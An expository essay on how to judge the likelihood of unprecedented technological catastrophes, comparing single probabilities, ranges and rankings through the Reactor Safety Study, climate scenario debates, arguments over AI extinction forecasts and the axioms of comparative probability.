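# Numerical Probabilities and Comparative Judgements for Unprecedented Technological Outcomes

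## What is being judged, and why it is hard to test

Governments, companies and engineers often have to judge how likely a technological outcome is before anything like it has happened. They can make a numerical estimate, giving the outcome a probability or a range of probabilities. They can also make a comparative judgement, saying which of two outcomes is more likely, and perhaps how many times more likely, without giving a probability for either.

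In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which gave both numerical probabilities and a comparative judgement for accidents at commercial nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had directed the three-year investigation. About 50 such plants were running in the United States, and reactors of their type had accumulated about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without any fuel melting. The study nevertheless estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and estimated that most melts would kill nobody. For the 100 plants that the industry expected to have by about 1980, it put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 people or more at one in a million per year, and judged that a meteor was equally likely to hit an American population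 centre and kill as many.

According to a history by the NRC, some officials at its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, hoped to use the study to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes, natural and man-made. Some of those catastrophes had a record. Hurricanes, for example, killed 1,000 or more Americans about once in 25 years, by the study's figures. Others had never been observed, so the team calculated their probabilities with techniques similar to those it used for reactors, which means the meteor comparison was between two calculated probabilities.

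### Rare and unprecedented outcomes

Hurricanes that kill 1,000 people are rare, but an analyst can still estimate their frequency by dividing the number of cases by the number of years, though the estimate is shaky if there are few cases. When an outcome has very few cases, analysts can sometimes count its precursors, which are smaller failures that could lead to it. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff review events at American nuclear plants and rank them by conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given that the event has occurred. Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, of which staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 as potential precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Although these events were recorded, staff still have to calculate the conditional probability for each one.

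An unprecedented outcome has no past cases to count. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and colleagues, 2014) gives nuclear weapons as a past example. The first atomic bombs were a thousand times as destructive as other weapons, and hydrogen bombs were a thousand times more destructive again. Hiroshima was bombed only six years after Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt. In 1939, nobody could have calculated the frequency of nuclear war from the history of earlier wars.

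Whether an outcome counts as unprecedented depends partly on how one describes it. By 1975 no American commercial plant of the usual type had had a core melt, but pumps, pipes and valves had failed many times, and operators and maintenance crews had made many mistakes. Rasmussen's team started from data on these ordinary failures, worked out which combinations of them would melt a core, and added up the probabilities of those combinations. This method, which engineers call probabilistic risk assessment, gives a probability for an outcome that nobody has seen, provided that the analysts have found the combinations that matter.

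### The forms a judgement can take

Some likelihood judgements commit the assessor to more than others. The table lists the forms of judgement from least to most informative, with examples from the NRC figures for a reactor accident that kills 1,000 people or more.

| Form | Example | What a decision-maker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The reactor accident is less likely than an earthquake with the same death toll | Choose which to tackle first, if both do equal harm and cost the same to reduce |
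| Order of magnitude | Non-nuclear events with large death tolls are about 10,000 times likelier | See whether the gap is wide enough to survive an error of a few times either way |
| Ratio | The earthquake is 20,000 times likelier | Weigh a difference in likelihood against a difference in harm or cost |
| Range | Between one in 5,000,000 and one in 200,000 per year | Check the risk against a legal or agreed limit |
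| Single probability | One in 1,000,000 per year | Calculate an expected loss and compare it with the price of a safeguard |

The order is not strict, since a range from nearly zero to nearly one is less useful than a good ratio. But a range gives some information about the absolute level, the probability of the accident itself, which a ranking or ratio does not. Dividing every probability in the study by 100 would leave all the rankings and ratios unchanged, even though the accident would be a hundred times less likely.

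Some decisions depend on that level. The team put the chance of an accident causing $150 million of property damage at about one in 100,000 per reactor per year, an expected loss of $1,500 a year for each reactor. A safeguard that prevents only that damage is worth buying at $500 a year but not at $10,000. Knowing that such accidents are less likely than destructive hurricanes would not help the buyer decide. Knowing the ratio of the two probabilities would help only if the buyer also knew how often the hurricanes occur, because the buyer could then calculate the probability of an accident.

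### Reference classes and Knight's distinction

A known frequency usually comes from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to stand in for it. Suppose 40 of a town's 10,000 brick houses burned in the last ten years, as did 12 of its 400 houses with wood stoves. A brick house with a wood stove belongs to both sets, so its owner can put the ten-year risk of fire at 0.4 per cent or at 3 per cent. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates the question of whether an event has one true probability from the question of which class an assessor should choose, and argues that the problem is not really a problem, but the owner still has to choose a figure.

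The difficulty is worse for an unprecedented outcome, because it has no past cases and any class that does have them consists of something else. The economist Frank Knight built his account of business profit on situations of this sort. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he sorted probability judgements by the classes that support them. One can calculate the chance of a six on a perfect die without throwing it. For the chance of a fire, one has to collect statistics on buildings that are only roughly alike. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works has no valid basis for classing his case with others, and Knight called the manufacturer's judgement an "estimate".

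Knight reserved "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable ones. The practical difference is whether cases can be grouped, which is impossible for a situation that occurs only once. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost. Fire insurers do the same for building owners by pooling their risks.

Knight observed that people do express their confidence as a fraction, even though others often cite his distinction as a reason to give no number under uncertainty. He added that for a single isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. But he denied that such a fraction measures an objective chance. He also held that the boundary is a matter of degree, since anyone can form a class by defining similarity loosely enough. Insurers, he noted, can tell with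 some accuracy whether a particular building is a higher or lower risk than its group, and by how much. Their comparison is worth money because the group has a known loss rate.

### How one checks a probability

With enough forecasts and outcomes, one can check an assessor without settling what the probabilities measure. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such outcomes occur. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on 200 different days and it rains on about 20 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on 60, the forecasts were much too low. This check requires some of the forecast events to occur. For forecasts of one in 20,000, an examiner would need 20,000 of them to expect a single event if the forecasts were right.

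A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not.

Suppose two assessors judge the same catastrophe, one putting its probability for the coming year at one in 1,000 and the other at one in 1,000,000. If the year passes without the catastrophe, their Brier scores differ by about a millionth. If the catastrophe happens, the scores are 0.998 and 0.999998, which still barely distinguish the assessors. Under a logarithmic rule, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, their penalties would differ clearly, at 6.9 and 13.8, but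 only after the catastrophe. Until then, each year without one gives a slightly better score to the assessor who gave the lower number, whether or not that number was more accurate.

### What an event-free record shows

A long period without the event rules out some high probabilities. If p is the chance of the event in any one year, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation for n above 30 to surgeons who had reported no complications in a series of operations.

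Thirty years without an event therefore put an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the annual probability. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 event-free years. The 200 reactor-years available to Rasmussen's team gave a bound of 1.5 per cent per reactor-year, 300 times their own estimate of one in 20,000 for a core melt. Experience alone could have supported that estimate only after about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years of operation for 100 plants. The reduction from 1.5 per cent to one in 20,000 came from calculation, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

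An earlier estimate shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts how the Atomic Energy Commission, relying on a poll of experts, put the probability of a reactor accident with 3,400 deaths in the range of one in a million per reactor-year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Rasmussen's team later put the probability of its worst case, with 3,300 deaths, at about one in a billion. The two groups used different models of an accident, so they were not estimating quite the same thing. Still, their figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, and 200 reactor-years without such an accident are compatible with both.

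The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. Kent (2004) stresses in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the absence of an event puts an upper bound on the risk but is also consistent with a risk of exactly zero. Using the bound in further calculations is not cautious either, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that it can backfire. In the reactor case, a planner who took 1.5 per cent as each plant's annual melt rate would expect three melts every two years from 100 plants, and might shut them all down only because the record is short.

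The rule also requires independent events and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. Fifty reactors that share a faulty valve design do not supply fifty independent tests in a year, because one hidden flaw can threaten them all. Constant probability is even harder to defend for a technology that engineers keep changing. The NRC team warned against multiplying its figure by 1,000 to get the risk from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because it expected the later reactors to be different and probably safer. Design changes can also add new hazards. Years without an accident under the old design are therefore weak evidence about the new one.

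A long record is very informative about a hazard that has stayed the same. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived to bound that rate. With a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so rates much above one in 14,000 per year would give humans less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years. Ruling out every rate that makes the chance of survival less than one in ten gives an upper bound of one in 87,000 per year.

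An obvious objection is that only survivors can keep such a record. In the paper's model of this effect, the bounds move by less than a factor of two if the ability to keep records arises by chance at a constant rate. If it always takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, the record carries almost no information, but the paper calls that assumption implausible. The bounds cover only natural hazards, and the paper states that no similar guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare.

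Comparative judgements are also hard to test. If someone ranks one catastrophe as more likely than another, nobody can check the ranking while neither has occurred, and even the first occurrence is weak evidence. Suppose that one outcome is twice as likely as the other each year, and that both are improbable and independent. The less likely outcome will still come first about one time in three. If the ratio is ten, it will come first about one time in eleven. Including hurricanes and plane crashes in a ranking can make it look well tested, because they have long records, but the positions of the unprecedented outcomes remain untested.

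The dispute over whether to put a probability on a catastrophe from advanced AI arises from the same lack of past cases. Like Rasmussen's team in 1975, an assessor has to rely on something other than a count of such cases. Assessors may or may not be better at judging which of two outcomes is more likely than at estimating the probability of either. When is a comparison more reliable than a number, and when is it enough for the decision at hand?

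## Arguments for and against giving a number

In 2001, climate researchers argued over whether to assign probabilities to futures that nobody could count. Two decades later, people debating AI made several of the same arguments.

### The dispute over emissions scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000. It contained 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and gave no likelihood for any of them. Emissions depend on population, economic growth and technology, and the report called accurate prediction of such a complex system "virtually impossible".

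The climatologist Stephen Schneider asked for probabilities in *Nature* the following year. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied that social and technological futures cannot be assigned probabilities.

In *Climate Change* (2006), Schneider again argued that a politician who has to weigh global warming against housing, security and clean water needs to know the odds as well as the consequences. He asked colleagues who called the social future unknowable why everyone was not working to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid. Such an impact would be catastrophic, but its odds are about one in 100 million per year. He put the chance of "nasty events" from climate change at one in two or more. He added that if scientists refuse to give odds, politicians will have to guess what the scientists think.

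The asteroid example shows why policymakers want odds, but it doesn't show that anyone can supply them for emissions. The asteroid figure rests on a record of several strikes of that size in 600 million years, while twenty-first-century emissions have no such record because the century happens only once. Schneider accepted that any probability for them would be subjective and might deserve little confidence. The IPCC took a similar view of the climate system in its 2001 assessment. *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities are not Always Explicitly Distinguished*, part of that assessment, defined a probability as the degree of belief among the assessment's authors and reviewers, and called such judgements unavoidable for systems that nobody can fully test.

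People react to emissions forecasts, which is one reason to treat emissions differently. A forecast of very high emissions may lead governments to cut them and so make the forecast wrong. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered such behaviour largely unpredictable. They saw more promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which give the likelihood of an outcome if, for example, governments follow a particular policy.

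Readers supplied their own probabilities when the scenarios were published without them. Some IPCC authors defended calling six illustrative scenarios "equally sound", and Wigley and Raper (2001) treated the scenarios as equally likely in their projections of warming. But the result of equal weighting depends on whether one weights scenarios or storylines. Three of the six illustrative scenarios were variants of one storyline, a fast-growing global economy called A1, and the other three storylines had one scenario each. A1 therefore gets a probability of 50 per cent if the scenarios are weighted equally, but 25 per cent if the storylines are.

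Schneider also asked his audiences to compare two scenarios, an egalitarian, sustainable world and a rich, polluting one that relies on fossil fuels. Of the thousands of people who raised their hands, he counted no more than half a dozen who thought the egalitarian world more likely. The audiences were not a random sample, but even a perfect survey of this kind would yield only a ranking. That ranking would be evidence against giving the two scenarios equal weight, but the designer of a sea wall still wouldn't know how much weight to put on high emissions.

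Ratio judgements can provide that weight if the list of outcomes is complete. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, divided the range of possible emissions in 2100 into six intervals. They asked climate experts which interval in each of the 15 possible pairs was more likely, and by how much. Since the six probabilities must add up to one, the ratios determine them. For example, if there were only three intervals and the middle one were twice as likely as each of the others, the probabilities would be 25, 50 and 25 per cent.

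Most of the experts did not consider the intervals equally likely, though they disagreed widely about which were likelier. Their answers also varied with policy. In one group, 16 of 18 experts gave a lower median for emissions under the 2015 Paris Agreement than under existing policies. Nobody can yet say whether the answers are accurate. For a future without new policies, the experts' median was about 58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, against 87 billion for six computer models. Some experts who were approached did not fill in the survey because they objected to putting probabilities on scenarios.

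### Numbers that do not come from numbers

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, advised people not to make up probabilities without a decent basis for them, although he holds that the laws of probability govern all reasoning under uncertainty. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. A baseball player catches a ball without calculating a probability for each place it might land, and would probably do worse if he tried. Someone who turns a vague feeling into "one in a thousand" should not expect events given that probability to happen about once in a thousand times.

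Yudkowsky's main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the world. A conference speaker had put the chance of a flaw in the safety argument at one in 1,000 or more, and the chance of disaster given a flaw at the same, which makes the overall chance of disaster at least one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted that the safety argument could be wrong but objected to the "air of authority" this doubt gained from the figures. He also pointed out that more physics could never remove the doubt, because any new paper might be wrong too. He suggested debating a general rule instead, such as whether to ban every physics experiment whose safety is less than certain, so that people would think of more past cases and more consequences.

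Yudkowsky admitted that his judgements about the risk from the Large Hadron Collider were inconsistent. A lottery device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did, which implies that he put the collider's risk below one in a million. But he did not think he could make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which implies a risk above one in a million. He did not resolve the contradiction, because adjusting one answer to fit the other would make him more consistent but not more accurate.

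One of these judgements compares the collider with a lottery with known odds, and the other compares it with an imagined series of claims. Two reasonable comparisons can disagree about whether the probability of the same outcome is above or below one in a million, so refusing to make up a number does not avoid the difficulty.

The baseball analogy is also weaker for catastrophes that would end the world, because nobody has had practice judging them comparable to a player's thousands of catches. A regulator who bans an experiment must also explain the judgement behind the ban, which a player does not have to do for a catch. Yudkowsky did see some benefit in stating even rough probabilities, because they can expose errors such as judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts.

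### Disagreement, accountability and action

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives more weight to this benefit. His *Bayesian Mindset* describes a debate in the US Congress about public spending. A Democrat speaks of families in need, and a Republican replies that the bill will reduce the wages of future generations. A listener cannot tell whether they disagree about the effects of the bill or about whose welfare matters more. If each side gave probabilities for the effects and said how much it valued them, the listener could tell. Over time, people could also use the record to see which side made better predictions.

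He also appeals to decision theory. Several theorems show that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they assign a probability and a value to each outcome. On this view, someone who refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Suppose a company turns down a $1 million safeguard that would certainly prevent a $1 billion loss. If it cares only about money, it is acting as if the probability of the loss is below one in 1,000.

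But the refusal shows only an upper limit on the probability the company has in mind. A belief that the probability is one in 2,000 would explain the choice, and so would a belief that it is one in a billion. The theorems also apply only to people who choose consistently, and Karnofsky says that real people probably don't. So the argument shows that a decision commits people to a probability above or below a threshold, but not to a specific number.

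Karnofsky suggests finding a number by imagining a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The most a person would pay for the ticket and the least they would sell it for give a range of probabilities. He would not pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, or sell it for $20, so his probability lies between 20 and 80 per cent. This method fails for human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the money, so the ticket is worthless at any probability. A person could compare extinction with a lottery instead, but that is one of the two comparisons that gave Yudkowsky contradictory answers.

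Karnofsky cites the blogger Scott Alexander as evidence that intuitive numbers can be accurate. Alexander publishes predictions every year on subjects from world events to his own life, and he is very well calibrated. These predictions come true or fail within a year, so he gets regular feedback, which forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe don't provide. Karnofsky acknowledges that the approach as a whole has a limited track record.

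He also warns of what he calls "modesty probabilities". People often give an unlikely outcome a probability of 1 or 10 per cent because they do not trust themselves to go lower, even if they feel it is almost impossible. If the outcome would be terrible enough, drastic action seems necessary even at 1 per cent.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against forecasts of AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a government acting on a probability of human extinction from AI has to explain that number to the people its policy would harm. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would harm everyone who benefits from open models. They largely agree with Alexander, who has defended giving probabilities to unique events in general. But they object to basing public policy on forecasts of human extinction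 from AI because, they argue, none of the ways a forecaster could justify such a forecast works.

One way to estimate a probability is to use past cases. Car insurers have data on similar drivers. Their estimates may vary by 20 per cent depending on the data they choose, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. For human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

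A forecaster can also rely on theory. Like Schneider, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss asteroid impacts, but they treat them as an exception. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the size of an impact to its frequency, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't cover loss of control.

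The only remaining basis for a number is personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 100 or more, and the reasons forecasters gave were mostly speculation, with hardly any quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers are guesses.

These objections are strong against anyone who presents 3 per cent as a measurement, but they also apply to comparative judgements. Someone who claims that AI is more likely than an engineered virus to cause human extinction also has no past cases or tested theory to rely on. The claim is less precise than a number, so it would be true across a wider range of probabilities, but the evidence for it is no better.

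Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules could also raise the forecasts. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a figure near the top of their range.

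The argument about scoring is weaker than the one about selection. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million. The logarithmic rule rewards reporting the average, about 0.5 per cent. That is near the top of the range, but it is the correct figure for calculating expected loss, so the rule does not distort the decision.

Critics also complain that people interpret the same number in very different ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the probability of catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Yet this example also supports Karnofsky, because if she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how far her view was from the experts' view.

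A reader's comment below the essay makes a separate objection, that the probability of a catastrophe depends on the precautions people take. One can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on controlling their systems in order to sell them. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would lower the probability, which a single overall figure does not show. Two conditional probabilities, one with the measure and one without it, would show this, but they are no easier to justify.

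### Can a track record show who is right?

Forecasters who cannot explain their numbers might still earn trust through their past results. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an overall score hardly reflects how well someone judges very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability p of every event they forecast, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports p. G also reports p but never goes below 1 per cent, much like someone who gives modesty probabilities.

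F is the better forecaster by construction, but each of them would have to forecast about a hundred million events under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95 per cent chance of the better score. G's minimum affects only one event in 100, and even then it worsens G's score very little. If e is the minimum, 0.01, F's average advantage per event is of the order of e² under the logarithmic rule and e³ under the Brier score, while the scores have a variance of about 0.1. The number of events needed is roughly the variance divided by the square of the advantage, so it grows as 1/e⁴ for the logarithmic rule and 1/e⁶ for the Brier score.

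This calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events, so that most of the variation comes from one of them having harder questions or worse luck. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever p is at least 1 per cent, and much of the luck cancels out. Where p is below e, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic rule is

p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)).

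Integrating this from p = 0 to p = e gives an average advantage of about e²/4 per event. The variance of the difference between their scores comes almost entirely from unlikely events that do happen, and it is also about e²/4. For a 95 per cent chance that F is ahead, the average advantage has to be 1.645 times its standard error. The number of events needed is then

1.645² × (e²/4) ÷ (e²/4)² ≈ 10.8/e²,

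or about 108,000. Under the Brier score, the average advantage is e³/3 and the variance e⁴/3, so the number is about 8.1/e², or 81,000.

| Events forecast by F and G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, with probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| The same events, with probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| The same events, all with probabilities below 1 per cent | About 1,100 | About 800 |

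The figures for shared events are approximate because they depend on few occurrences. Among 100,000 events, about 1,000 have a true probability below 1 per cent, and about five of these will happen. G's forecasts imply that ten will, so the test depends entirely on distinguishing five occurrences from ten.

Few forecasters will answer 100,000 questions, but about 1,000 are enough if the examiner asks only about improbable events, as the last row shows. Larger errors are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 per cent to events whose true probability is one in a million. After 300 such forecasts, probably none of the events will have happened. If 1 per cent were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling a systematic overestimate of such risks "simply empirically undetectable".

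Their other objection is that, regardless of the number of events, a good record on one subject does not show understanding of another. Someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections would persuade few people that aliens will land within a year. Similarly, 300 questions about bank failures and volcanic eruptions could show that a forecaster handles small probabilities well, but not that the forecaster understands how an AI system might escape control.

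### Policies that need no agreed probability

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development. They see a use for forecasts of AI's benchmark performance and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on such questions.

The climate debate had already produced a method for choosing policies in this way. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) deals with what it calls deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on the right model, its probabilities or the values by which to judge the results. Analysts usually estimate probabilities first and then choose the policy with the best expected result. The paper proposes starting with the policies instead. An analyst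 runs each policy through thousands of simulated futures, finds those in which it does badly, and looks for inexpensive ways to protect against them. The aim is a robust policy, one that does reasonably well across most of the futures.

This approach considers probabilities at the end of the analysis. For one climate strategy, the analysis showed how likely severe damage and high climate variability would have to be before another strategy became preferable. Decision-makers can then judge whether the probabilities are that high, which is easier than agreeing on exact values. When the argument over scenarios returned, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a letter to *Nature*, defended this approach and added that it can prevent delays caused by relying on one scenario.

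Lempert and colleagues admitted that the analyst's choice of models and ranges is subjective. They also thought the usual procedure is probably more useful if science can set clear limits to the problem or there are few ways to hedge.

Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible is much stricter than requiring it to be robust. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion, has $200 million of everyday benefits and would prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the catastrophe cannot happen, the safeguard loses $800 million, so it fails the stricter test. Yet it is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above one in 12,500. In a robust analysis, analysts would report that threshold and leave decision-makers to judge whether the probability is above it.

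Another reader commented below the essay that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that policies should also do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a political principle about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty, and one can accept it without believing that the risk is low.

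A range of probabilities is a possible compromise, since much of the criticism concerns precision. Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005) objected in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* that a single probability assumes more precision than the evidence allows. They also rejected the common remedy of adding a separate level of confidence, because telling people that there is a 99 per cent chance of rain, but that one has very little confidence in this, would only confuse them.

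### A priority without a probability

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that contained no numbers. Signed by many leading AI researchers and company heads, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but praise its bluntness. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

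The statement compares priorities, not likelihoods. A signatory might think that extinction from AI is much less likely than a serious pandemic but deserves similar attention because it would be worse. People who put the probability at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent could both sign. This probably made the statement more persuasive, since in experiments cited by Kandlikar and colleagues, people put more trust in vague sources that agreed than in precise sources that disagreed. But it also hides the kind of disagreement that Karnofsky wants to make explicit.

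A comparative judgement can put a risk on a government's agenda, but it cannot settle how much the government should spend. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction in a world of eight billion people. If that risk is 1 per cent, the measure prevents eight million expected deaths. If it is 0.01 per cent, the measure prevents 80,000. A government might accept a much higher cost in the first case than in the second, but the comparative judgement is compatible with both.

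## When a ranking amounts to a probability

Ranking two or three catastrophes by likelihood puts almost no constraint on their probabilities. Comparing combinations of outcomes as well, and comparing outcomes with lotteries, would constrain them much more. The theory of comparative probability takes "at least as likely as" as its basic idea and describes when a set of such judgements fits at least one assignment of probabilities, and when it fits exactly one.

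### De Finetti's axioms

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who regarded probabilities as degrees of belief, proposed rules that a ranking should obey. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* lists five. In these rules, an event is a set of possible outcomes, Ω is the event containing every outcome, and ∅ is the impossible event, containing none. X ≽ Y means that X is at least as likely as Y, X ≻ Y means that X is more likely than Y, and X ∪ Z is the event that X or Z happens.

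| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Non-triviality | A certain event is more likely than an impossible one | Ω ≻ ∅ |
| Non-negativity | No event is less likely than an impossible one | X ≽ ∅ |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as likely as Y, and Y as Z, then so is X as Z | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Totality | One can compare any two events | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Additivity | Adding the same new outcomes to both events does not change their order | If Z shares no outcome with X or Y, then X ≽ Y exactly when X ∪ Z ≽ Y ∪ Z |

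Suppose a company is about to launch a new rocket. Its engineers assume that exactly one of three things will happen, which is a strong assumption for a new machine: the rocket reaches orbit (a), breaks up in flight (b) or explodes on the pad (c). They judge a more likely than b, and b more likely than c. Additivity then settles most of the other comparisons. For example, {a, c} must be more likely than {b, c}, because a is more likely than b and c is in both sets. The only comparison left open is between success, a, and failure of any kind, {b, c}. If the engineers judge failure more likely, they have ranked every event.

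Under this complete ranking, the probability of reaching orbit is between a third and a half, that of a break-up is between a quarter and a half, and that of a pad explosion is between zero and a third. Probabilities of 35, 33 and 32 per cent fit the ranking, and so do 49, 48 and 3 per cent. Reaching orbit is 1.1 times as likely as a pad explosion in the first case and 16 times as likely in the second. An insurer of the launch pad would charge very different premiums in the two cases.

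If outcomes are ranked from most to least likely and only one of them can happen, the outcome in tenth place cannot have a probability above 10 per cent, because the nine above it are at least as likely. The ranking sets no lower limit on that probability, which could be one in a billion.

### A ranking that fits no probabilities

A probability assignment p fits a ranking if X ≽ Y exactly when p(X) ≥ p(Y). Every assignment produces a ranking that obeys the five axioms. De Finetti conjectured that the reverse also holds, so that every ranking that obeys them fits some assignment. As *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a ranking of the events formed from five outcomes. The ranking obeys all the axioms and includes these four judgements:

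| Less likely | More likely | What the probabilities would have to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} | p₄ < p₁ + p₃ |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} | p₂ + p₃ < p₁ + p₄ |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} | p₁ + p₅ < p₃ + p₄ |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} | p₁ + p₃ + p₄ < p₂ + p₅ |

In each of the first two columns, outcomes 1, 3 and 4 appear twice and outcomes 2 and 5 appear once. Adding the four inequalities therefore gives 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅ on both sides. This sum would have to be smaller than itself, so no probabilities satisfy all four inequalities.

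The first three inequalities together imply that {2, 5} is less likely than {1, 3, 4}, which contradicts the fourth. De Finetti's axioms do not rule out this contradiction because additivity only relates comparisons that differ by adding the same outcomes to both events or removing them from both. The events {2, 5} and {1, 3, 4} share no outcomes and together include all five, so there is nothing to remove or add.

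Such a mistake is easy to make. If the outcomes had probabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 sixteenths, all four pairs would be exact ties, so someone whose beliefs were close to these could make the four judgements without noticing anything wrong. But it could cost them money. Suppose they hold four tickets, each of which pays a dollar if the event they judged less likely in one of the pairs happens, and they will pay a cent to swap each ticket for one on the other event in that pair. They would spend four cents on the swaps, and the new tickets would pay exactly as much in total as the old ones whatever happened. If outcome 1 occurs, for example, two tickets win either way.

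The logician Dana Scott turned this observation into an axiom in 1964. The axiom applies to any two equally long lists of events, X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ, such that every outcome belongs to as many events on one list as on the other. If Xᵢ ≽ Yᵢ for every i, then Yᵢ ≽ Xᵢ must also hold for every i, so the two events in each pair are ranked equally likely. Scott proved that a ranking of finitely many events fits at least one probability assignment if and only if it satisfies this axiom along with non-triviality, non-negativity and totality.

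Konek explains the proof in terms of gambles like the ticket swaps. The gambles that are favourable according to a person's judgements, along with all their combinations, form one set, and the gambles that are unfavourable according to those judgements form another. Scott's condition ensures that the two sets do not overlap, so a plane can separate them, and the position of that plane gives the probabilities.

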